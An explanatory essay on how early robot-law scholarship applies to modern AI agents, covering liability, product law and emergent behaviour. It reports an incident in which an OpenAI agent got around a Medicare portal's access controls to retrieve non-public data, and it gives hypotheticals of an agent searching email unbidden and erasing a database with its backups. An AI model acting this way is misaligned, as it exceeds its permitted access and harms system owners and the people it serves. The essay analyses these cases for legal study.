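# What robot law scholarship of the early 2010s anticipated about today's AI agents

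## What was robot law, and what did its authors mean by a robot?

Robot law is the study of how legal rules, including those on injury, crime, privacy and contract, apply to machines that act with some independence from their makers or owners. It took shape in North America between about 2012 and 2016, among a small group of lawyers, engineers and philosophers who read each other's drafts at an annual conference, We Robot. They wrote mostly about hardware such as drones, surgical robots, driverless cars and military machines. Lawyers now use much of these writers' vocabulary to argue about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account to pursue a goal over many steps. How well the vocabulary fits AI agents depends a good deal on what these writers meant by "robot", and they did not all mean the same thing.

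### The conference and its books

The We Robot conference first met on 21 and 22 April 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law. Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has written up nearly every meeting, names three law professors as co-founders in *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (net.wars, 2026): Michael Froomkin of Miami, Ian Kerr of Ottawa, and Ryan Calo, now of the University of Washington. The school's conference page credits only Froomkin. The founders wanted lawyers and engineers to think about the coming conflicts while designs and rules could still change.

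The programme of We Robot (2012) gives a fair idea of the field's concerns. Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, opened with a paper on how to think about robots in law. F. Patrick Hubbard spoke on liability for physical injury from "sophisticated robots". Calo moderated a panel covering legal rights for social robots, sex robots and consent, and robot-assisted interrogation, and the weekend closed with four papers on military robotics. Most of this concerned machines with bodies, but the definition of a robot was already loose. At We Robot (2014), two presenters demonstrated stock-trading software under the name "trading robots", and later that afternoon Smart quizzed the audience on what they thought a robot was.

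The founders edited the field's first collection, *Robot Law* (2016), and launched it at that year's meeting. It has an introduction by Froomkin and fourteen chapters, which cover, in turn, definitions, responsibility, social meaning, law enforcement and war. Calo, Froomkin and Kristen Thomasen followed it with *Robot Law: Volume II* (2025). Most of its contributors had spoken at the conference. Reviewing the second volume, Holohan (2025) contrasts the first book's foundational questions with the second's focus on systems that are already embedded in society and that work, in some respects, without overt human decisions.

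The conference moved in the same direction. By 2019, according to Grossman, the participants saw less near-term danger in robots than in a "pile of math that does some stuff". The programme of We Robot (2026), held in Berlin, includes a paper on large language models and legal indeterminacy, and another on negligence in "agentic AI" by Veronica Paternolli and Calo, one of the scholars who built robot law.

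Three works from this circle matter most here. They were published between 2015 and 2019, so "early 2010s" fits the conversations better than the publications. Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) came first. The abstract in Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) shows that he had his main ideas in place by March 2014. He presented the draft at We Robot on 5 April that year, and the California Law Review published the finished article. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied in the journal's online companion in June 2015 with *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, gave the opening paper at We Robot (2016) on 1 April and published the final version as *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had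 little control over.

### Out of internet law

Calo, Balkin and Froomkin had all written about the internet before they wrote about robots, and Calo wrote his article as a sequel to that work. Legal academics had founded a field they called cyberlaw in the mid-1990s. Calo argues that a new technology has a few essential qualities that distinguish it from earlier ones and determine what lawyers fight about. For the internet he lists connection (anyone can reach anyone, cheaply and at any distance), collaboration (people share and alter the same digital objects) and control (whoever designs the system can watch and steer the people who use it). Disputes over jurisdiction, copyright and privacy followed more or less directly from these qualities. Calo reasoned that anyone who could identify the essential qualities of robotics in advance could predict the next set of disputes.

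Robot law was open to an old objection. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, had told an early cyberlaw conference that a law of the internet made as much sense as a "law of the horse". People sell horses and get kicked by them, so many cases involve horses, but collecting those cases teaches nothing about sales or injuries. Lawrence Lessig, one of the founders of cyberlaw, answered that studying the internet did teach something general, namely that software can constrain people as effectively as statutes do.

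Calo took a middle position. He considered a technology legally exceptional if its arrival required systematic change to laws or institutions to keep, or deliberately replace, an existing balance of values. The change had to go beyond a few new statutes but did not need to amount to a breakdown of the legal order. The railway qualifies by this test because it arguably drove the spread of negligence as the ordinary measure of liability, and radio qualifies because it led to a new federal commission. Calo thought robotics would qualify too.

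Balkin liked Calo's article but rejected its method. He denied that technologies have essential qualities that lawyers can identify and apply. He argued that what matters is which features of social life a technology makes newly salient, and that these change as people find new uses for it. In the mid-1980s, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 that was a minor part of how people used one. Balkin pointed out that Calo's own list of the internet's essential qualities was drawn up in hindsight, after two decades of use.

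This disagreement affects how one would analyze AI agents. Under Calo's method, an agent raises the legal problems of robots to the extent that it shares their qualities, so one can check it against his list. Under Balkin's, the list may be out of date, and one has to look at how people are using agents and which existing rules those uses run into.

### Sense, process, act

Calo's definition starts from one that engineers already used, in which a robot must sense the world, process what it senses, and act on the world. A laptop with a camera can sense and process to some degree, but it does not act on its surroundings. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but its operator does the processing. A driverless car does all three on its own.

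Each of the three comes in degrees. Sphero, a programmable toy ball, registers little more than its orientation, its distance from the player and whether someone is shaking it, while the PR2, a research robot, carries dozens of sensors and combines their readings into a model of the room. Even remote-controlled machines do some processing of their own. NASA's Mars rover will not necessarily carry out a command that would send it over a cliff, and the da Vinci surgical robot adjusts the surgeon's movements to make them more precise. Some military drones fly themselves to a point the operator clicks on a map.

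"Act" is the difficult word to define. If lighting up a screen counts as acting, then a smartphone is a robot and the definition is too broad to be useful. But flashing lights can set off epileptic fits, and people sometimes act just by speaking, as when they agree to an oral contract. Calo's working assumption was that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and that merely providing information in an intelligible form is not acting. A robot "in the strongest, fullest sense" is a physical object that can exert itself physically.

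He then described a hard case for his own rule, in which a projected figure of a person seems to walk about a room. The program behind the figure has sensors and speakers, can interact with visitors, and can order takeaway food on a line of credit. Calo thought it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts upon the world.

Without the projected figure and the room, the example is a program that can spend money on somebody's behalf, which is quite close to an AI agent with a payment account. Calo's definition therefore includes software agents, but only through an example he offered as a borderline case. Most of what he then wrote about injury and liability assumes a robot in the fullest sense of the word.

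Balkin and Elish took a broader view than Calo. Balkin did not distinguish sharply between robots and what he already called "AI agents". He expected the boundary to blur and warned that insisting on it would lead lawyers to overlook economic or emotional harms. Elish placed robots, machines, automation and autonomous systems on one spectrum of computational technologies that do what people used to do, which includes both an autopilot and a purchasing agent. An AI agent is therefore a marginal robot for Calo but an ordinary case for Balkin and Elish, and it would be unfair to hold either of them to Calo's emphasis on bodies.

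Calo's three essential qualities of robotics are as follows:

- **Embodiment** is a robot's capacity to act physically on the world, and so to injure people and damage property.
- **Emergence** is useful but unpredictable behaviour that nobody specified in advance.
- **Social valence** is the tendency of people to respond to robots as if they were social beings.

Calo thought these qualities reinforced one another, because people more readily treat a thing as social when it has a body and seems to move on its own. Balkin recast social valence as the substitution effect, in which people treat a robot or AI system as a substitute for a person or animal in some respects but not others.

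### In what sense this was "pre-deep-learning"

Deep learning had its breakthrough while these authors were writing about robot law. In deep learning, a computer trains a neural network with many layers by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings until the network's outputs fit the examples. In the autumn of 2012, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This was about five months after the first We Robot conference and well over a year before Calo presented his draft.

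Their examples do predate deep learning. Calo drew on drones, surgical robots and driverless cars, and, for software, on high-frequency trading programs, a satirical Twitter account that swapped the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews, and an artist's bot that bought things at random on Amazon. His example of machine invention is the "Creativity Machine", a program that reportedly produced a patentable improvement to the toothbrush after Gillette fed it some parameters. Elish's main cases, a reactor control room in 1979 and an airliner's flight computers in 2009, are older still. Some of these systems were surprising, but each did one kind of thing, and none could take an arbitrary request in plain English and work out how to carry it out.

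Robot law scholars also knew about learning machines. Calo described systems that users give goals and then train, and he cited a robot that learned to flip pancakes by evaluating its own attempts. Balkin wrote repeatedly of "self-learning" systems and expected AI agents to "churn out novels". Elish mentioned deep learning, but only as a problem for future research on safety certification, because it is hard to see how anyone could certify a system without fixed bounds.

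Calo was also cautious about the technology. He expected robotics to advance mostly by solving known technical problems and cutting costs, and he saw little reason to think that artificial intelligence would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future. The machines these writers pictured can reasonably be called "pre-deep-learning", if the label refers to the kind of technology and not to a date.

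### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The probabilities come from training. The developer starts with a network with random settings, has it guess the next token across an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the settings slightly after each guess to make the right answer a little more likely. Further rounds of training reward replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. This turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions and works through problems. No one writes down what the model should reply to a particular request.

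On its own, such a model only produces text, so by Calo's test it informs and does not act. To make an agent, a firm wraps the model in an ordinary program that can do things, and lets the model's text control that program. It works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, all as text.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it.
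3. The program carries out the call by loading a web page, say, or running some code or submitting a payment.
4. The program adds the result to the text and runs the model again, which produces the next step.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer toner for under $80. The model requests a search, and the program returns three listings. The model selects the cheapest cartridge that fits and goes to the shop's checkout, which returns an error because the delivery address is missing. The model then uses the email tool, finds the address in an old invoice, and completes the order. Nobody had told the agent whether it could search old email.

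The loop fits Calo's formula fairly well. The agent senses through the results its tools return, processes them with the network, and acts through tool calls. A paid order is a change in the world, and the manager did not have to read anything and act on it herself. The agent has no body, but the program that ordered the takeaway didn't have one either.

Up to three parties are behind the toner order. The developer is the firm that trains the model, the deployer is the firm that puts an agent built on that model into service, and the user is the person who gives the agent its task. Sometimes one firm is both developer and deployer.

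### The basic kinds of liability

If the agent orders four hundred cartridges instead of one, or sends the company's invoices to a stranger, someone will ask who should pay for the mistake. Robot law scholars drew their competing answers mostly from American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and three of its concepts recur throughout their work.

Negligence is harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person also has to show foreseeability, meaning that the defendant could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred.

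Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. Its most important form here is strict product liability, which applies to commercial makers and sellers of defective products but not, as Calo notes, to someone running a lemonade stand.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another committed, most often an employer for an employee. The employer is liable only for wrongs the employee committed within the scope of the job.

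Foreseeability matters outside negligence too. Calo points out that it is still required where liability is otherwise strict, and that courts also use it to decide whether an act fell within the scope of employment. This is why a machine that surprises its makers troubles lawyers more than one that is dangerous in foreseeable ways, such as a chainsaw.

### How to grade an old prediction

A text about a new technology can be right or wrong about three separate things:

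- **The description.** Did the authors say correctly what the machines would be like and what people would use them for?
- **The mechanism.** Did they identify why such machines would cause trouble, for the people around them and for existing rules?
- **The legal forecast.** Did courts and legislatures then do what the authors expected?

Early writing about the internet described the technology well and identified how it would strain the law, but some of its forecasts were wrong. Information did cross borders cheaply and freely. American courts could hear a case against an out-of-state defendant only if that defendant had deliberately done business in the state, and this rule was hard to apply to a website that anyone could open from anywhere. In a case about the trademark Zippo, a federal court had to decide whether a website accessible in Pennsylvania was enough for a plaintiff to sue a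 Californian company there, and it answered by distinguishing interactive sites from passive ones. Some of the boldest writers went on to forecast that the internet would become a separate sovereign, beyond the reach of any existing legal system. Instead, courts adapted the ordinary test, and by 1999, as Balkin recounts, it was clear that states could control much of what happened online.

The grades can also diverge in the other direction. Elish based her idea on a nuclear plant and an airliner, which look nothing like a program that reads email. But her mechanism requires only a person who is nominally in charge and has little real control, which could exist in any setting, so a poor match in the description does not count heavily against it. Legal forecasts need a different caution because courts can rule only on the disputes people bring to them, often years after the harm. If a predicted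 change in the law has not happened yet, the prediction may be wrong or just early.

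## Does an agent need a body to do the harm robot law worried about?

Embodiment is the quality on Calo's list that an AI agent most obviously lacks. Grossman (2018), in *Deception*, calls physical risk the obvious answer to why robots are different, and repeats Smart's remark at the first We Robot: "My iPad can't stab me in my bed." An agent running on that iPad can't stab anyone either, but it can empty a bank account, delete a company's records or break into somebody else's computer. Whether Calo's argument applies to such an agent depends on why he thought a body mattered, and his main reason was a set of legal rules that had protected software makers for decades.

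### The rules that protected software

Computers have always failed, and it is often hard to tell who is at fault because one machine may run programs written by many people. Calo recounts how American courts limited liability early on. They treated lost data as intangible for insurance purposes and strictly enforced the warranty terms in sales contracts. They also applied the economic loss rule, which bars most negligence and product claims for purely financial harm, without injury or damage to other property. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), for example, a federal appeals court barred a claim for lost data under this rule. Calo found a contrary case, in which a New York court refused to excuse the utility Consolidated Edison for a mistaken cut-off that involved a computer. But most customers had got used to computer failures, and Calo observed that few people would think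 of suing Microsoft because Word crashed and destroyed their manuscript.

Strict product liability did not help people harmed by software much either, because courts generally took a "product" to be a tangible thing. The standard example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous. The court held that the information in the book was not a product, so its errors could not be product defects. Calo borrowed the case from an essay by the law professor Nora Engstrom about 3D printers, which make solid objects from a downloaded file. If someone prints a toothbrush at home and it cuts their gums, no shop has sold them a toothbrush, and the file may not count as a product. Engstrom worried that people injured this way would go without compensation.

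Congress further protected websites with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. If a user commits fraud through Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

Calo described all this as a compact underlying the digital revolution. Lawmakers and judges could afford to shield the industry, and so encourage innovation, "precisely because information was at issue". He then argued that robots would put the compact under strain, in roughly these steps:

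1. Robots run on the same sort of code as computers. People copy it, alter it and combine it with other people's code, and nobody can test it completely. Two physically identical robots may behave quite differently because of a small difference in their software.
2. Unlike a word processor's errors, a robot's can injure people and damage property.
3. The economic loss rule does not apply to physical harm. Courts had already allowed lawsuits to go ahead where faulty software injured someone.
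4. Congress would find it hard to pass a Section 230 for robots, because physical harm could result and because the free speech arguments for the original statute would be mostly irrelevant. In a footnote, Calo observes that more speech may cure bad speech, but more fire does not cure arson.
5. The existing compromises would therefore "plausibly unwind in the coming decades".

Calo thought robotics needed outside developers to tinker with its platforms as much as personal computing had, and that heavy liability could discourage firms from letting them.

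The argument is persuasive for robots, but it lumps together rules that depend on different facts. The economic loss rule depends on the kind of harm the victim suffered. The tangibility rule depends on the kind of thing the defendant sold, which is why the mushroom eaters lost their product claim despite severe physical injuries. Section 230 depends on who supplied the offending information. A robot's body gets a plaintiff past the economic loss rule and probably makes the robot a product. For an agent without a body, each rule needs a separate answer, and the answers need not match.

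Section 230 is the easiest of them. When an agent places a wrong order or deletes a file, the complaint is about the effect of a command that the agent's own model generated, not about something another person posted. A defendant might still invoke the statute if, for example, an agent repeated a third party's false statement, but most of what agents do that websites don't seems to fall outside it.

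### Informing and acting

Calo expected courts to deal "more and more" with the line between informing and acting. His examples show that line blurring within a single product. Some cars warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, and others push back through the steering wheel. Surgical robots can let a surgeon feel an organ as resistance in the controls. A picture can also cause physical damage by startling someone. One of Calo's colleagues dropped and broke a phone when a spider seemed to run across it. The spider was an exterminator's advertisement inside a fitness app. Calo compared this with the old rule that someone who shouts "snake" on a hiking trail to frighten a walker is liable if the walker jumps and gets hurt.

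An agent that submits a payment or erases a file is acting under Calo's test, as was the room with a line of credit that he imagined. A chatbot that explains how to erase a file only gives information, since the user still has to erase it.

Calo's definition of acting covers the agent, but his account of why acting matters for liability mostly doesn't, because it rests on physical harm. If the program in the projected room ordered $5,000 worth of noodles, it would have acted on the world, but the person whose credit it spent would have suffered a purely financial loss. The rules that Calo expected to weaken would still apply to that loss in full. He noticed such cases and discussed automated trading and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but he classed them under emergence rather than embodiment.

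### Balkin's objection

Balkin thought "embodiment" was a misleading name for what Calo had in mind, because computers have always had bodies, and even a laptop can break a toe if someone drops it. He took Calo to mean that robots can cause harm because of how their programming interacts with their surroundings. If programmability and interactivity cause the harm, that harm can be emotional or financial as easily as physical.

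Balkin pointed out that several of Calo's own examples, including flash trading and automated copyright infringement, pose no physical threat to anyone. Some non-physical harms could still be catastrophic, such as destabilizing a securities market. Balkin also noted that algorithms could act on both sides of the supposed boundary between physical and non-physical effects. They could lock gates, change the temperature of a house, buy and sell securities, or defraud and console people. A smart home that orders the groceries and controls the heating has physical, economic and social effects at once. Balkin did not want lawyers to "shoehorn" all of these into the physical category.

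Balkin argued that physical injury seemed so important to Calo because of a choice judges had made. In the 1980s and 1990s, they chose to limit liability for economic losses from digital technology, so a digital technology that could physically injure people stood out. If they had chosen differently, a robot's ability to injure people would have seemed much less remarkable.

Ordinary uses of agents support Balkin's view of the technology. An agent might spend too much, delete the wrong thing, or get into a system it has no permission to enter. In each case the harm comes from a program that chooses its next step in response to what it finds and has the tools to carry out that step. Adding wheels or an arm would not make any of these mistakes more likely or more harmful. An agent without a body can also cause physical harm, for example by switching off the refrigeration in a cold store whose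 controls it can access.

Still, Balkin's point about judges leaves much of Calo's argument intact. If physical harm matters because of legal doctrine, it will matter for as long as courts apply that doctrine, even if the distinction between physical and other harm no longer fits the technology.

### An intrusion without a body

An incident in Australia in 2026 provides a test of this question. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was working on a request to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way past the portal's controls and retrieved both public and non-public data.

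OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

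Nobody was hurt, nothing broke, and OpenAI says no patient lost any privacy. The Australian government's response suggests that a machine's conduct can be legally serious without causing physical harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the response, which includes mandatory safety and security rules and a dedicated AI safety regulator with powers to impose significant penalties. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct, if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The suggested wording does not mention physical injury.

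Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, defended the plan with a physical comparison, saying there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". The plan is not yet law, and Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken any law. But the episode fits Balkin's description much better than Calo's. The government reacted to a program that had interacted with a system in a way its makers had not asked for, and the program's lack of a body made no visible difference to how seriously the government took the matter.

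### When software counts as a product

The tangibility rule has changed more since 2015 than the rest of the old compact. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent a lot of time talking to the company's chatbot characters. The defendants argued that product liability could not apply to their app, Character.AI, because it was a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two practising lawyers, note that this argument rested on the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

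In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the product claims. Florida's test for strict liability does not define "product", so the court had to reason from scattered precedents. Some courts had held that the ideas in a video game or film are not products, even if they inspire someone to kill. Others had looked at how an app works. For instance, a Florida trial court had found that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product in a case where the plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver.

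The court sorted Garcia's complaints the same way. Some concerned what the characters had written to Sewell. Others concerned the design of the app, which did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. It therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The court also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

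The court did not rely on Calo's distinction between informing and acting. Character.AI only talked, which puts it on the informing side of his line, yet the court was willing to call it a product. The court instead distinguished between a design and the ideas conveyed through it. That distinction should suit agents even better, because a complaint that an agent deleted the wrong folder is not about ideas the agent expressed. The *Winter* court had already remarked in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might deserve different treatment from a book.

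How far other courts will follow *Garcia* is uncertain. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen. The agreement in principle also covered suits by other families, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). No appeals court had reviewed the product ruling by then, and a trial court's decision on a motion to dismiss binds no other court. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending design-based analysis to AI systems, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one early ruling.

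OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In a group of California cases that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm and deaths, it calls the chatbot a "software based service" in its filings. According to an article in the National Law Review, the product-or-service question is one of several that remain unsettled, and OpenAI's description would be decisive if a court accepted it. In October 2026 the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued, among other things, that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

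The European Union settled whether software is a product by expressly listing it as one in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces its 1985 product liability law. Software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. DataGuidance (2024), a legal news service, highlighted a recital that treats the developer of software, including an AI system, as a manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, with some help from presumptions where the technology is complex.

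The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the older law, at least until its maker substantially changes it. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date, and claimants will sue under the national version. The directive also keeps a form of the distinction in *Winter*. Information as such is not a product, so an e-book with bad advice about mushrooms is still not covered.

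Calo left this question open, writing that the tangibility rule "may—or may not" extend to robot software. He correctly expected challenges to the rule, but he thought they would involve machines that turned code into physical force. In the American cases, they have involved programs that hold conversations. Most of the plaintiffs still allege death or injury, so the harm they claim is physical even though the programs have no physical form.

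### An erased database

Most mistakes by business agents will injure nobody. Suppose a mail-order firm pays a software company $60,000 a year for an agent that tidies up its customer records. One night, while merging duplicates, the agent deletes the entire database, along with the backups its account controls. The firm spends $300,000 reconstructing what it can and loses $1.7 million in profits before trade returns to normal, for a total loss of $2 million.

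The firm's best claim is probably in contract, against the company that supplied the agent (the deployer). It first has to show that the deployer broke a promise, which may be difficult if the contract offered the agent "as is". Many business software contracts also exclude lost profits and cap liability at one year's fees. If this one does, the exclusion reduces the claim from $2 million to $300,000, and the cap reduces it to $60,000, or 3% of the loss. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, though some make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. If the firm had negotiated both clauses away, it could claim the full $2 million, provided the lost profits were a foreseeable result of the breach.

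Under American tort law, the firm will probably recover nothing. Its lawyers might argue that the agent negligently destroyed the database, or that the agent was a defective product, but both claims would face the economic loss rule. To get around the rule, they could argue that the database was "other property", separate from the software the firm was paying for, and that the agent destroyed it just as a fire would have. This argument has some merit, since the firm had built up the database itself over years and could have sold it, but *Transport Corporation* is authority against it. State law varies, and a court that accepted the argument could in principle allow recovery of the full $2 million.

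The firm might even be worse off if it persuaded a court that the agent is a product, the argument that succeeded in *Garcia*. In 2013, Florida's supreme court limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases, so the rule would apply and the firm would again have to argue that the agent damaged other property. If the agent is a service, the firm can at least try a negligence claim, although it would have to show a duty separate from the contract. A company with a deleted database and a grieving parent therefore have opposite interests in whether a court calls the software a product.

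The firm could also sue the developer that trained the underlying model. It has no contract with the developer, so no contractual cap applies, but the economic loss rule generally does. The developer will also argue that it neither chose the tools nor gave the agent access to the backups.

Under the EU directive, the firm cannot claim even if it can prove a defect, because only natural persons can claim, not companies. Unlike the old law, the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes. A sole trader is a natural person but still could not claim for an erased customer list. Someone whose agent erased their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but not if they could restore them from a backup for free, because then there would be no material loss.

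National law may be more generous to businesses. Under the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to extend its product liability rules to property that people use for work, reasoning that the directive did not regulate such damage. Whether a business can use a similar rule for erased data will depend on the country.

The table compares the database loss with two other $2 million losses, assuming that the agent was defective and the same contract applies. In the second case, the agent also runs the building's equipment and switches off the refrigeration. In the third, it moves a loading door at the wrong moment.

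| What the agent does | Contract with the supplier | American tort law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the firm's customer database | Up to $60,000 | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Spoils the firm's chilled stock | Up to $60,000 | Up to $2 million, unless the contract also limits tort claims | Nothing |
| Injures a visitor to the warehouse | No contract, so no cap | Up to $2 million | Up to $2 million |

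The same agent with the same defect could cause all three losses without a body of its own. The result changes in American tort law at the second row, where the loss becomes physical, and under the directive at the third, where the victim becomes a private person. European lawmakers have partly dropped the distinction between physical and digital harm by letting people claim for lost data and medically recognized psychological injury. They still distinguish between people and businesses, and pure economic loss is still not enough to start a claim.

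### Is physical harm still special?

American law still treats physical harm as special when a plaintiff seeks compensation. Calo's forecast that the old compromises would unwind has come partly true for the definition of a product, but not for the economic loss rule, which is most relevant to agents in ordinary business use. He wrote of "the coming decades", so it is too early to say he was wrong, but he gives no reason for the rule to weaken when the harm is only financial.

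The rule has respectable reasons behind it. Physical injury is worse than financial loss, which money can fully make up for. Financial losses also spread in a way that injuries don't. If one company's ordering system goes down, its suppliers lose sales, their workers lose shifts and the café next door sells fewer lunches. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Businesses can also protect themselves. The mail-order firm could have kept a backup under a separate account, bought insurance, or paid more for a supplier who accepted a higher cap. If courts let it recover $2 million in tort after it had agreed to a limit of $60,000, the agreement would mean very little.

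The last reason is a good one when the person who lost data was a customer, as was nearly always the case with desktop software. Someone who lost a manuscript because Word failed had at least chosen to use Word. Calo cites a writer from 1979 who thought that computer users might be "consciously accepting the risks of defects" because they did not want to wait for a better machine.

This reasoning is weaker for agents because they interact with strangers. Services Australia had not bought anything from OpenAI, agreed to a cap, or had a chance to refuse the risk, but its staff still had to confirm the vulnerability and secure the portal. In an American court, a negligence claim for such costs would face the economic loss rule, even though the victim could never have bargained over them. This seems to me the best argument for changing the rule, and it applies whether or not the intruder has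 a body.

American law already makes an exception for some intrusions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute from 1986, lets victims of unauthorized access sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, even if no one was injured and nothing tangible broke. The loss usually has to reach $5,000. But the statute applies to people who gain access intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI had asked its agent only to research medical spending.

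## Does "emergence" describe how AI agents surprise people?

Nobody told OpenAI's agent to get around the controls on the Medicare portal. Calo called behaviour that nobody specified "emergence", the second quality on his list. The term suits AI agents better than embodiment does, since it does not require a body. But writers of the time also had ideas about where such behaviour would come from, and those ideas fit today's agents less well than the term does.

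### Simple rules and useful surprises

Calo took the idea from the science writer Steven Johnson, whose book *Emergence* (2001) is about how low-level rules add up to sophisticated results. The usual example is an ant colony, where each ant follows a few simple rules without a plan, but together the ants accomplish tasks that look intelligent. Calo thought roboticists wanted something similar in machines, which would adapt to circumstances rather than just repeat instructions. Writing separate code for every behaviour is slow, so a user would set a goal and train the machine to reach it. The pancake-flipping robot learned this way. A robotic butler from Carnegie Mellon and Intel seemed to try several methods of pulling apart an Oreo cookie.

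Emergent behavior had to be useful as well as unpredictable, so random behavior didn't qualify. The Creativity Machine's toothbrush was valuable to Gillette because no engineer there had thought of it. Calo described such systems as "unpredictable by design". Removing every surprise would also remove much of their value to customers. The same is true of AI agents, which people use because they don't want to spell out each step.

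Calo avoided the word "autonomy" because it suggests that a robot somehow decides how to act. He saw little to gain, and arguably much to lose, from "pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent". In a footnote he criticized a book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that proposed treating software as though it had intentions. He objected on practical grounds that this pretence sometimes serves the law's goals and sometimes hinders them, and that the book offered no theory for telling which.

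Balkin agreed that "emergence" was the more helpful word, "at least at this point in history". He summed up the problem as "Code is lawless", reversing Lessig's slogan that code is law. He meant that people may not be able to constrain software that learns for itself.

### Programs that surprise each other

Some early trouble came from programs that reacted to one another. Calo cites the Flash Crash of 2010 and a book listed on Amazon the following year for $23.6 million.

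The book was *The Making of a Fly*, a work of developmental biology. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The rival's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

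The Flash Crash was more complicated, but American regulators traced part of it to a similar loop. A fund's program was selling a very large number of futures contracts at a pace tied to the previous minute's trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The two pricing programs did what their owners had told them to do, and neither learned anything. The result was emergent in the same sense as the ants' behavior, because it appeared only when simple parts interacted, but it lacked the usefulness that Calo had in mind. It also shows that a program can surprise its owner without changing. This is the better precedent for AI agents, but most of the worry at the time was about machines that do change.

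### The responsibility gap

A philosophical version of that worry predates robot law. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. The maker specifies what a machine will do, and whoever operates it as specified accepts responsibility for the consequences. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control in both cases, and the operating manual transfers that control from the maker to the operator by describing how the machine will behave.

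A machine that learns in use doesn't fit this arrangement, because it no longer follows the rules it was built with. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. In another of his examples, a robot dog starts galloping because it has learned that this saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so their makers have to accept that they will make some mistakes.

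He concluded that society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone because no one had enough control over what the machine did. Robot law writers shared much of this view. Calo, for instance, expected an emergent system to improve at a task over time "even when unaided".

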